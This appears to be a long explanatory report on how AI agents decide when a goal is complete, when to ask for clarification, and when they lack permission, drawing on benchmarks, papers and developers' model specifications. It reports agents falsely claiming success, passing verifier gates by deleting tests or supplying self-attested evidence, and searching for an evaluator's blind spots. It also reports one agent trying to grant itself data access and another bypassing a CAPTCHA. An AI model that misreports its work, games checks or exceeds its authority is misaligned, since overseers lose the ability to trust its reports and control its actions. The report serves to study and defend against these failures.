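| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but their success rates differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL completed 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it carried on, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite fault, falsely claiming success in 69.9% of all episodes. Its completion and success rates differ by only about four points, largely because it completed so few tasks that misreporting them could not lower its success rate much. Across the ten models the researchers analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

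Better execution didn't always improve agents' decisions about when to stop. When the researchers told agents that their path was blocked or an object was out of reach, Gemini's success rate rose by 13 points and InternVL's by only 1.5. The 19.7-point gap shows that a single success rate can hide two faults with different remedies. It doesn't predict results for coding agents, because software agents usually get more feedback than these agents did, such as an error code after a failed command, and several of the models are old.

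A principal can find out which fault an agent has by recording its claim and keeping the verdict hidden until the run is over. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 25 simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent ends an attempt by calling a tool named "done", and a hidden verifier then scores the result. Nine combinations of model and harness together succeeded in 184 of 675 attempts, and the researchers list judging completion among the recurring difficulties. The verifier inspects the final state in 21 tasks, while in the other four it checks for a required event during the attempt, which an inspection at the end could miss. The support desk has the same problem, since an empty queue on Friday doesn't show that every customer got an answer within four hours.

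### Who decides

The agent can decide that it has finished, or the principal can leave the decision to a separate model or a program. A person can also decide, though rarely after every turn of a long run.

| Who decides | What the decision rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Anything the agent can open or run | It chose the evidence and may repeat its own mistake |
| A separate model reading the transcript | What the agent has shown in the conversation | It can't find what the transcript leaves out |
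| A program the agent can't change | The actual state of the work | It accepts any fault that its author didn't test for |

Claude Code uses a separate model, the small evaluator that reads the condition and the conversation at the end of each turn. According to Anthropic, the next step depends on its verdict:

- After "not yet met", the agent starts another turn.
- After "met", the program clears the goal and records it as achieved.
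- After "impossible", the program clears the goal and records a failure with the reason.

If a background task is still running when a turn ends, the program skips the evaluation. After 30 minutes of waiting, it has the agent look for stuck tasks.

The loop can also end without a verdict. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, the program stops, warns the user and leaves the goal in place. The program clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, but keeps it after a temporary one, such as an overloaded server.

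The evaluator's main limit is that it can't run commands. If the checkout agent times the wrong version of the service and shows 118 ms, the evaluator can't time the right one. Its "impossible" verdict has the same weakness. If the agent keeps reporting for ten turns that 120 ms is out of reach, the evaluator may return that verdict because it has only the agent's account to go on.

The user writes any limit on turns into the condition, so the evaluator judges that limit too. A condition such as "latency is under 120 ms, or stop after 20 turns" becomes true at turn 20 whatever the latency is, and the program would then presumably record the goal as achieved.

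According to OpenAI, Codex lets the agent decide when a goal is complete but requires an audit first. The instructions that restart the agent tell it to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. The agent may mark the goal complete only if that evidence supports doing so. Only the user or the system can pause the goal, clear it or declare the budget spent.

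Codex automatically starts another turn only when the goal is active and within budget, and no other work or user message is pending. If one of these automatic turns makes no tool calls, Codex doesn't start another. When the budget runs out, the agent is supposed to stop substantive work, summarise its progress and obstacles, and name the next useful step. OpenAI states that reaching the budget is different from completing the goal.

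| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on completion | A separate small model | The agent, after an audit |
| Can the decider open files and run tests? | No | Yes |
| Budget | A clause in the condition | A separate state set by the system |
| Goal that can't be reached | An "impossible" verdict | A report of the obstacle, if the goal asks for one |

Codex's audit can catch a stale benchmark reading by running the benchmark again, but the agent is checking its own work and might repeat a mistake, as Kimi did with the console. Claude Code's evaluator is independent of the earlier decisions but can't check the evidence it receives. For a goal like the checkout one, a script that times the service directly would be better than either. Claude Code can run such a script after every turn through a separate feature called a Stop hook.

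### Refusing to let the agent stop

In verifier-gated completion, the surrounding program blocks the agent from finishing until a verifier has accepted enough work. Cai and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing ordinary agents with gated ones, and with agents whose controller also tracked which items were finished and steered the agent towards the rest. In one set of tasks, agents had to find between 10 and 100 items, such as relevant source files, in three software projects. In the other, they had to complete 3 to 20 small data checks and repairs.

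| Model and task | No gate | Gate | Gate and progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, finding items, basic loop | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, finding items, LangGraph framework | 17% | 22% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, data tasks, either | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, data tasks, either | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The gate made false completion impossible, but it often didn't help the agent finish. On the data tasks, GPT-5.4 in the basic loop stopped early in 46% of runs without the gate and used its whole budget in every run with it. For GPT-4.1 in the LangGraph framework, the gate raised success at finding items by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 22.2), while progress tracking raised it by 41.7 points.

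The zeros on the data tasks are probably not all due to a lack of persistence. GPT-5.4 got no data items accepted in the ungated or gated runs, but it completed 42% to 46% of the same tasks with general-purpose memory software and no gate. The basic set-up must therefore have limited its performance. False completion was also rare on these tasks, appearing in only two of the 24 combinations of model and controller, at a rate of 17% in each.

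Commercial products had trouble with larger counts too. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each succeeded on seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items, but on only three of nine with a target of 100. The agents could query the verifier for the current count at any time, and a prompt telling them to keep a checklist didn't raise their success rate. Nine tasks is a small sample, and newer models have replaced both models. Still, a gate will be more useful if it returns the list of unanswered tickets when it refuses.

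A system that tracks progress must also be able to reopen a requirement it has marked as met. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier can change its status. With this design, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of desktop computer tasks rose from 31.6% to 62.2%. A rival framework reached 60.2% with the same model, so the rule about verified progress may account for little of the gain. The "invalidated" status is still needed, because checkout code that passed its correctness tests at turn 10 may fail them at turn 30. The final check therefore has to cover every constraint on the final version.

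### What a proof about the loop guarantees

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves two properties of a system with a gate. Each step in the system has a worker, a gate that the worker can't edit and a limited number of attempts. A job may have many steps, and a failure in a late step can send work back to an earlier one for repair.

One paper proves that no step can count as done unless its gate has returned a verdict, which the system keeps in a log designed to reveal tampering. The proof follows the branches of the program and shows that none of them depends on the agent's own claim to have finished.

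They also prove that the job must end, even though a repair gives steps their attempts back. The argument for the limit is short:

1. Let step i have at most mᵢ attempts, and let M be the sum of these limits over all steps.
2. Between one repair and the next, the job can use at most M attempts.
3. If the whole job may have at most R repairs, they divide it into at most R + 1 stretches.
4. The job therefore uses at most (R + 1) × M attempts.

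Three steps of five attempts each allow 15 attempts per pass, and two repairs allow two more passes after the first, so the limit is 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. A principal can work this out before paying for any of them. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole job, because if each step had its own allowance, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

The two proofs guarantee that a verdict exists, but not that it is right, so a bad gate can still accept bad work. The gate is independent only in that the worker can't write to it. If similar models wrote both, they may miss the same errors.

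Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested their own gates on deliberately damaged work, and found 47 that could pass because what they were meant to check was missing. For example, a gate that looks for failing tests passes if the agent has deleted all the tests. One of the real gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It recognised citations by the formats in its list of genuine cases, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that wasn't in the list.

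After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. That would put the error rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence if the pieces were representative, but they weren't, because the researchers had used them to find and fix the gates' faults. When the researchers damaged work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of it. A principal who tests a verifier on known bad work should keep some examples back until the repairs are finished.

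They also describe a fault called self-attestation, in which the thing being judged supplies the value that the gate checks. A gate that reads the latency from a file written by the agent has this fault, however strict its threshold. Claude Code's evaluator is also exposed to it because all its evidence passes through the agent's conversation.

The paper also shows that if a fixed program and a model must both accept the work, adding the model can't increase false acceptances, because anything that passes must still satisfy the program. It can only increase wrong rejections. For example, a shop could require both the benchmark script and a model's code review to accept the work. A mistaken or manipulated model could then delay the work but couldn't get a slow service accepted.

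### How verifier errors accumulate

A verifier that looks accurate on one check may be unreliable over a whole run. Suppose the goal is still unmet at each of 50 checks, and the verifier wrongly accepts the work with probability 0.01 each time, independently. It correctly rejects the work all 50 times with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the run has about a 39% chance of stopping too early.

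For n checks and an error rate of α, the formula is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ:

| Wrong acceptances per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk below 5% over 50 checks, the verifier must wrongly accept unfinished work no more than about once in 1,000 checks. The evaluator for Anthropic's goal command normally judges the work after every turn, but the command's guide gives no error rate for it, so a user can't tell which row applies.

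Wrongly accepting unfinished work usually does more damage than wrongly rejecting finished work, because acceptance ends the run. After a rejection, the agent takes another turn and the verifier checks the work again. If the verifier wrongly rejects finished work 10% of the time, independently on each check, the agent takes about 0.11 unnecessary turns on average.

This assumes that the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts unfinished work every time on 1% of jobs and never makes a mistake on the others. Its average error rate per check is still 1%, but the risk of stopping a 50-check job too early falls from 39% to 1%, because the errors all fall on the same few jobs.

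Correlation also makes a second opinion less useful. The table shows the risk over 50 checks if the principal has the same verifier repeat the check whenever it accepts the work:

| Type of error | One acceptance ends the run | Two acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% per check | 39% | 0.5% |
| Blind spot on 1% of jobs | 1% | 1% |

Repeating a check removes most random errors. If each check has a 0.01 chance of a random error, the chance of two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01. Repetition doesn't fix a blind spot, which needs a different kind of verifier, such as a script that measures the service directly. The console agent's seven extra turns of checking failed because of a blind spot. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the same request to re-check triggered on 54 of Kimi's 63 tasks but didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that the researchers read.

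The error rate may also rise during a run. When an evaluator explains a rejection, the agent can use the explanation to improve the work or only the evidence it presents. An agent that keeps changing its evidence until the evaluator accepts is searching for the evaluator's mistakes, even if nobody intended that. The formula would then understate the risk.

One remedy is to run the verifier only when the agent claims to have finished. With five claims instead of 50 routine checks, a 1% error rate gives about a 5% risk of accepting unfinished work. The benefit could be smaller in practice, since the verifier is more likely to wrongly accept work the agent believes is finished than work that is obviously half done.

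### Four ways to stop

A loop with only two states, "finished" and "keep going", will mishandle any job that can't be finished. *Finding the Right Fit* describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep automated programs out. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third sent a standard message twice, telling the model to continue with the original task. The model then used speech recognition software to solve the audio version of the CAPTCHA, and the run received full marks.

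Cai and colleagues' gate would have the same difficulty, because it blocks questions to the user as well as false claims of success. An agent needs a way to stop honestly, and the record needs a separate entry for each kind of ending:

| Ending | What justifies it | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The verifier accepts the final version, including every constraint | The final reading and the version tested |
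| Impossible | No permitted action could meet the goal | The requirements or facts that conflict |
| Blocked | The agent needs something that someone else could supply | The obstacle, the attempts so far and what would remove it |
| Out of budget | The run has reached its limit | The last verified reading and what remains |

Declaring a goal impossible requires the strongest evidence. Suppose the goal is to bring checkout latency under 120 ms, but every request has to wait 130 ms for the bank to reply, and the agent may edit only the shop's own service. No permitted change can meet that goal, and an engineer can confirm this by timing the bank's replies. If the agent has only tried six ideas that failed, the goal may still be possible, and the agent should keep working until it is blocked or out of budget. If the benchmark machine is unreachable, the job is blocked, not impossible, because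 someone can restart the machine.

A harness that ends a run for lack of progress shouldn't record the goal as impossible. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the OpenHands harness stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required content. On one of those tasks, Kimi had already worked out a design that passed in two other harnesses, so the task was possible. The agent needed a clearer error message.

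The program that runs the agent should enforce the budget, not the agent or a model reading the transcript. That program also needs a time limit on each command. In the same study, 34 runs in a harness called PI hung because their final command never returned. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that the system can still write a handover after a forced stop. For checkout, the handover might state that the current version has a latency of 135 ms, passes all correctness tests and charges once per order. It might also include the database query that still takes longest.

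## Deciding whether to ask or proceed

A blocked agent has to ask. More often, an agent could go on, but only by guessing at something its principal hasn't told it. Suppose the company tells its support agent to refund the customers hit by last week's outage, and the log shows two outages that week. The agent can refund the customers hit by the likelier one, or it can stop and ask. Asking takes up someone's time, but it may take less than correcting a wrong guess.

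### The value of an answer

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision theorist Ronald Howard measured the value of information by how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it. For an agent with a question, the calculation needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent's best reading of the request is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. An agent that proceeds will lose (1 − p) × L on average, and one that asks will lose c. It should therefore ask when

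(1 − p) × L > c

The table works three cases, with costs in minutes of people's time and a question costing five minutes:

| Case | p | L | Expected loss from proceeding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for one of two outages, with an hour's work to correct a mistake | 0.8 | 60 | 12 | Ask |
| The same refunds, when an earlier message points to one of the outages | 0.95 | 60 | 3 | Proceed |
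| Deleting apparent duplicates of customer records that have no backup | 0.99 | 2,000 | 20 | Ask |

The agent is more confident about the records than about the refunds, but it should still ask about them because rebuilding lost records would take about 33 hours. Solving the formula for p shows that an agent needs a confidence of 1 − c/L to proceed, which is about 92% for the refunds and 99.75% for the records.

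Rough estimates are often good enough. If the agent is 99% confident, it should ask about the records whenever the loss would exceed 500 minutes, so estimates of 1,000 and 4,000 minutes lead to the same decision.

The formula assumes that an agent that doesn't ask will act on its most likely reading, but a less likely one may be safer. Suppose "clear out the old tickets" means deleting them with probability 0.9 and archiving them with probability 0.1. Wrongly deleting them loses 2,000 minutes, and wrongly archiving them loses 10. The expected loss is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 minutes for deleting and 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes for archiving. The agent should compare asking with the action that has the lowest expected loss, so it should ask if a question takes five minutes and archive the tickets if it takes 15.

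### Answers that may be wrong

People answer questions in a hurry and sometimes get them wrong. If the answer is right with probability r and the agent simply follows it, asking costs c + (1 − r) × L, and the agent should ask only when

(r − p) × L > c

For the two outages, where p is 0.8, asking saves 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes if the answer is right 95% of the time, so asking is still worthwhile. If the answer is right 85% of the time, asking saves only 3 minutes.

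For the customer records, the agent is right 99% of the time, so the formula gives no reason to ask a principal who is equally accurate. But the agent can compare the principal's answer with its own reading instead of following it blindly. With two possible readings and independent errors, they will disagree in 1.98% of cases and both be wrong in 0.01%. If a 30-minute check resolves each disagreement, the expected time lost by asking is 5 + 0.0198 × 30 + 0.0001 × 2,000, or about 5.8 minutes, compared with 20 for proceeding.

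The person's errors won't be independent of the system's if the system's question suggests its own answer. Asking "Shall I remove the duplicates?" makes a yes more likely. It would be better for the system to say that two records share an email address but have different postal addresses, and ask whether they belong to one customer.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clarifying questions for an agent. They rewarded each question by how much the question and its answer raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. The simulated user gave details only when asked a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the model could have earned the reward with generic questions.

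This reward measures information regardless of the stakes. Settling a choice between two equally likely readings yields one bit of information, whether the choice is about a button's colour or deleting a database. An agent with a good question therefore still needs an estimate of L to decide whether to ask it.

### Looking it up

The agent may be able to find the answer itself. Suppose searching past messages takes the equivalent of half a minute and finds the answer 60% of the time, while asking takes 5 minutes. Searching first and asking only if the search fails takes 0.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.5 minutes on average, half as long as asking immediately.

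Under the version of OpenAI's Model Spec published in October 2026, models should not ask users for information they already have from earlier conversations. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group. The model should take the names of the three restaurants from earlier conversations instead of asking which company the user means.

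A search can also turn up a reason to ask. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an example in which a user tells the model to order a chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation email mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore the email or tell the restaurant unprompted. Thezvi points out that pad thai normally comes with peanuts, so the order itself is odd. That seems to strengthen the case for asking, even if it makes the example a poor way to teach the general principle.

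### Stating an assumption and going on

If the work can be undone, the agent can choose an interpretation, tell the principal which one it chose, and proceed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the Model Spec. A model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

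This works only if someone reads the note. Let a be the cost of reading it, U the cost of undoing work that the principal corrects early, and z the chance that the principal notices a wrong assumption in time. The expected cost is then

a + (1 − p) × (z × U + (1 − z) × L)

Suppose an agent's assumption has probability p = 0.8 of being right, and a wrong assumption wastes L = 60 minutes if the principal doesn't notice it. A note stating the assumption takes one minute, and undoing the work takes ten. If the principal notices 90% of wrong assumptions, the expected loss from proceeding with a note is 1 + 0.2 × (9 + 6) = 4 minutes, slightly less than the five minutes a question takes. If the principal notices only half of them, the expected loss rises to eight minutes and the agent should ask.

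A useful note is therefore short, appears before the results that depend on it, and explains how to change the decision. An example is "I counted a ticket as old if it was opened before 1 January, and you can change the date in the first line of the script." The same sentence would help little on page nine of a final report. A note doesn't help with a deletion that has no backup, because U is as large as L.

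She and colleagues take a stricter view: an agent is misaligned if it acts on one of several plausible readings without asking for clarification, even if its action fits that reading. This standard is sensible for their example, in which a user wants the agent to "handle" a payment request. It seems too strict for a draft document, where stating an assumption may serve the user better than delaying the work.

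### Early and late questions

Asking early saves rework. If two readings call for different work from turn 5 onwards and the agent asks only at turn 40, it risks wasting 35 turns. If there is a 20% chance that its reading is wrong, the expected waste is seven turns.

An agent that waits before asking can ask a better-informed question, and it may find that it doesn't need to ask at all. Suppose the checkout agent doesn't know whether its goal covers customers who pay without an account. Either way, it has to time the service and find the slow step, and it may discover that both kinds of customer wait for the same database query. A sensible agent does the work that both readings require, then asks before starting anything that suits only one.

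In Deng and colleagues' system, a model writes questions for the user after the agent has used a tool and received the result, for example when an attempt fails because the user left out a detail. This timing works well if the tool only looks up an order, but if it issues a refund, the money has already been sent by the time the system asks.

The time lost to a question also depends on when the principal is available. If the principal leaves at 18:00, a question at 17:50 might take five minutes, while the same one at 18:10 could hold up the work until morning. An agent that will run overnight should therefore look ahead for likely questions and send them together before the principal leaves. If each interruption takes five minutes, five separate questions take 25 minutes. One message with all five might take nine, allowing an extra minute for each question after the first. While it waits,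 the agent can continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answers.

### How far to trust the agent's confidence

The weak point of the rule is p, because it is usually the agent's own estimate. Suppose the support agent reports 95% confidence in its readings but is right only 80% of the time. With L at 60, it will calculate an expected loss of 3 minutes and proceed, but the true expected loss is 12 minutes, so it should have asked. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be systematically overconfident, so errors in this direction are more likely.

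It also matters what the agent is unsure about. Matsnev has agents report separate figures at every step for their confidence that the action will move the task forward and their uncertainty about whether the request is fully specified. A single confidence figure would not distinguish between these kinds of doubt. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because the shop has many similar ones, in which case it should take care, or because the user never gave a size, in which case it should ask.

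In Matsnev's method, the agent asks whenever its uncertainty about the request reaches a fixed threshold. Howard's reasoning implies that the threshold should vary with the stakes. If the reported uncertainty were a true probability of misreading the request, the right threshold would be c/L, or about 8% for the refunds and 0.25% for the customer records.

An agent is calibrated if, among all the readings it holds with 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be right. The usual test sorts past cases into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. For example:

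| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points. A principal who has this record can correct the agent's figures by treating a stated 95% as 80%.

Besides being calibrated, an agent needs to tell which requests it is likely to misread. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every reading and is right 80% of the time is calibrated, but it can't use that figure to choose which requests to ask about. With L at 60 and c at 5, it should ask every time, at five minutes each. If it could separate the 60% of requests that it always reads correctly from the 40% that it gets right half the time, it would ask only about the 40%, and the average time spent would fall to two minutes per request.

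Conformal prediction avoids relying on the agent's figures by checking them against its record. KnowNo, a system for robots that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied the method to asking for help. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl beside a plastic one, a language model rates the possible next steps. The robot asks if more than one of them passes a cut-off. A principal could set a cut-off for a support agent's readings in the same way:

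1. Collect n past requests for which someone has confirmed the right reading.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the right reading, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate ε and sort the scores from low to high. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new request, score every possible reading in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off. Proceed if exactly one remains, and otherwise ask.

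With 99 past requests and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the agent keeps every reading it considers at least 15% likely. If the probabilities are 90%, 6% and 4%, one reading remains, so the agent proceeds. If they are 70%, 20% and 10%, two remain, so it asks.

The guarantee follows from how the scores are ranked. If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right reading is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right reading is kept. This holds even if the agent is badly overconfident.

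The agent will therefore proceed on a wrong reading in at most 10% of all requests. The error rate can be higher among the requests on which it proceeds. If it asks for clarification on half of all requests, it could misread up to 20% of the rest. The guarantee fails if the right reading isn't on the agent's list, or if the requests change, as they would after a new product launches.

When a mistake would do more harm, the tolerable error rate is lower and the procedure needs more confirmed cases to set a cut-off. For the customer records, the tolerable rate is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, which requires at least 399 confirmed cases. With fewer, the agent has to keep every reading and always ask.

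KnowNo uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible outputs, but Matsnev points out that most commercial services don't expose them. The principal can use the agent's stated confidence instead, since the argument requires only a ranking. However, no ranking is possible if the agent claims the same confidence, such as 95%, for everything.

### Permission to act

An agent can be certain what its principal wants and still not be allowed to take the next step. Suppose the checkout agent may edit only the checkout service, but could reach 120 ms by switching off the shop's search page. The goal is clear, so p is 1 and the expected loss from a misreading is zero. According to the formula, the agent should proceed, because the formula doesn't account for whether the agent is allowed to take an option.

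In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while inventing workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes requiring fresh authorisation from outside the agent whenever the task changes materially, so that permission for the new action depends on the surrounding system rather than on the agent's drive to finish.

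Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

The same article describes an imaginary employee, Emily, who asks for view access to a dashboard. If two dashboards match her description, the agent asks which one she means, and her answer is enough to clarify the request. If the agent later seeks a different level of access, it needs fresh confirmation, because she agreed to only one request. Even then, Emily can authorise the agent only to submit a request for her. Someone else may have to grant the access, so the agent sometimes has to ask one person what a request means and another for permission.

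Permission can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. In *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, Wee imagines an agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers, after checking a live register each time. An update lets it use stored approvals instead. Months later it orders £40,000 of goods from a supplier that has since lost its approval. The order is within the spending limit, but the live check that safeguarded the original permission is no longer in place. Wee compares this with a principle in American agency law, under which an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer consent. The principle applies to human agents and not directly to software, but a company can adopt it by listing the changes that require a permission to be reviewed.

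A strict rule could be harmful in an emergency. If a fault is double-charging customers every minute and nobody answers the agent, most people would want it to stop the payments. The principal can prepare for this by giving the agent a narrow emergency power in advance, such as permission to pause checkout but not to change anyone's data. That is safer than letting the agent decide when its limits no longer apply.

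### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, including when to ask. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to judge situations that their instructions don't address while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In thezvi's summary, the model should seek clarification as needed, and check with the user when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection or when it finds a new opportunity they might want. It may help the user reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as one they have made.

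In one example, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. The model should check once and place the order if the user confirms the exception. It doesn't need to check if the request already mentions the exception. Clubic adds that the model should order cupcakes for a child's school class without asking, presumably because that isn't an impulse purchase.

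The Spec is stricter about agreed limits. In Clubic's account, a model booking a business trip to London must propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then may not exceed either, even in the user's interest. In another example, a user wants a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

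Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also says the model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can significantly delay long autonomous tasks, it says Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question while it continues to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

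This is close to Howard's calculation, where c is the downside of waiting and L is the damage. OpenAI's examples give a model less to weigh and set firmer boundaries. That fits thezvi's broader comparison, which describes the Spec as rules of action and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. The difference may matter little in clear cases, since under both documents an agent should stop before it deletes the customer records.

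Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Before the October revision, OpenAI measured compliance with the Spec as a whole at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Imperfect compliance is another reason to enforce a spending limit in software.

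### The case against asking often

Each question interrupts someone, and usually disrupts their work for longer than it takes to type a reply. Stark Insider (2026) complains in an opinion piece that agents hand back the reviews, sign-offs and judgments that a person can't delegate to another agent, so the bottleneck moves instead of disappearing.

People who receive too many requests may also approve them without reading. In a hypothetical company, a supervisor sees ten requests a day, one of them harmful, and catches it 90% of the time. If the agent starts sending 200 requests a day and the supervisor, now skimming, catches a harmful one only 20% of the time, the extra questions have made the company less safe. When deciding whether to ask, an agent should therefore consider how much attention the question will take away from later ones.

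A person may carefully approve every step without approving the result. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, observes that a record might show 47 approvals but not what they were leading to. Someone who agrees to each of 47 small database changes has not necessarily agreed to replace the database. An agent should therefore describe the outcome it is working toward and ask whether the person wants it, as well as asking about any single risky command.

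Asking more questions also doesn't reliably produce better work. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, agents called an untrained question-writer 4.2 times per task and succeeded 14.9% of the time, slightly less than the 15.4% without it. They called a trained version only 1.3 times per task and succeeded 17.8% of the time. The comparison doesn't support asking more questions, and it is only weak evidence for the training, because the differences come to about two tasks in each of two small test sets.

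These are good arguments against badly chosen questions, and the formula already allows for them, because a higher c means fewer questions. They don't justify failing to ask before a serious mistake. Choosing questions better can reduce both interruptions and errors. She and colleagues built a guard that checks whether the request, the tool's documentation or the history supports each part of a proposed action. On one set of office tasks, a simple model judge interrupted 31.2% of the runs that succeeded and missed 32.4% of the misaligned ones. The guard interrupted 13.0% and missed 18.7%.

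The principal can make many of these choices in advance. GitLab's *Decide where human judgment stays* recommends sorting the steps of a job by their stakes and how easily someone can reverse them, naming one person accountable for the result, and reviewing the sorting regularly. Standing permission helps with routine work. In one of the Spec's examples, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking.

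A recurring question is a sign that the written goal has a gap. If the agent asks 40 times a month whether to refund a late delivery, answering takes 200 minutes. Agreeing on a sentence that permits such refunds up to $50 might take 20 minutes, and the principal has to write it only once.

### When an agent should ask

A principal can put these triggers into the goal itself. The agent should ask when:

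- the expected cost of a wrong reading exceeds the cost of a question, and the agent can't find the answer itself;
- the next step can't be undone, unless the agent has explicit permission for it and its record on similar steps is long and clean;
- the next step needs money, access, data or tools beyond what the principal granted, however sure the agent is that the principal would agree;
- two instructions conflict, or the agent can reach the threshold only by breaking a constraint;
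- something on which the goal or a permission depended has changed;
- the agent is about to start work that suits only one of several plausible readings, and a note of its assumption might go unread.

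## How well agents recognise an unclear goal

A rule about when to ask is useful only if the agent detects that something is missing. If the support agent overlooks the second outage in the log, it will choose which customers to refund without asking. Researchers test for this by removing a fact from a complete task and recording whether the agent fails, guesses or asks.

### Removing facts from working tasks

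Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests of agents. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, removed four kinds of information:

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | The limits and rules | "List top customers", without saying whether revenue or orders decide |
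| Input | Which file, tool or data to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background that insiders take for granted | "Send the report to the team", when there are several |

Each incomplete task went through the same steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, split the instructions into separate pieces of information. It rated how badly the task would go without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
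2. The same model rewrote the task with one or two important pieces deleted.
3. Agents attempted the incomplete task several times.
4. The researchers classified the task by how those attempts ended.

A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result, and divergent if some attempts succeed but they don't all end the same way. The final set has 121 outcome-critical tasks, 94 divergent ones and 70 benign ones. The researchers discarded a fourth group, in which the deletion had produced a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age limit from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, and an agent that lists them all has made no mistake.

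This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about whether a request is unclear, but the classes depend on which agents made the attempts. A more capable agent might find an unnamed file by searching the folders, which would change the task's class from outcome-critical to benign.

The table shows success on 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents choose and use external tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. All five models date from late 2025.

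| Model | Complete task | One piece removed | One removed, could ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
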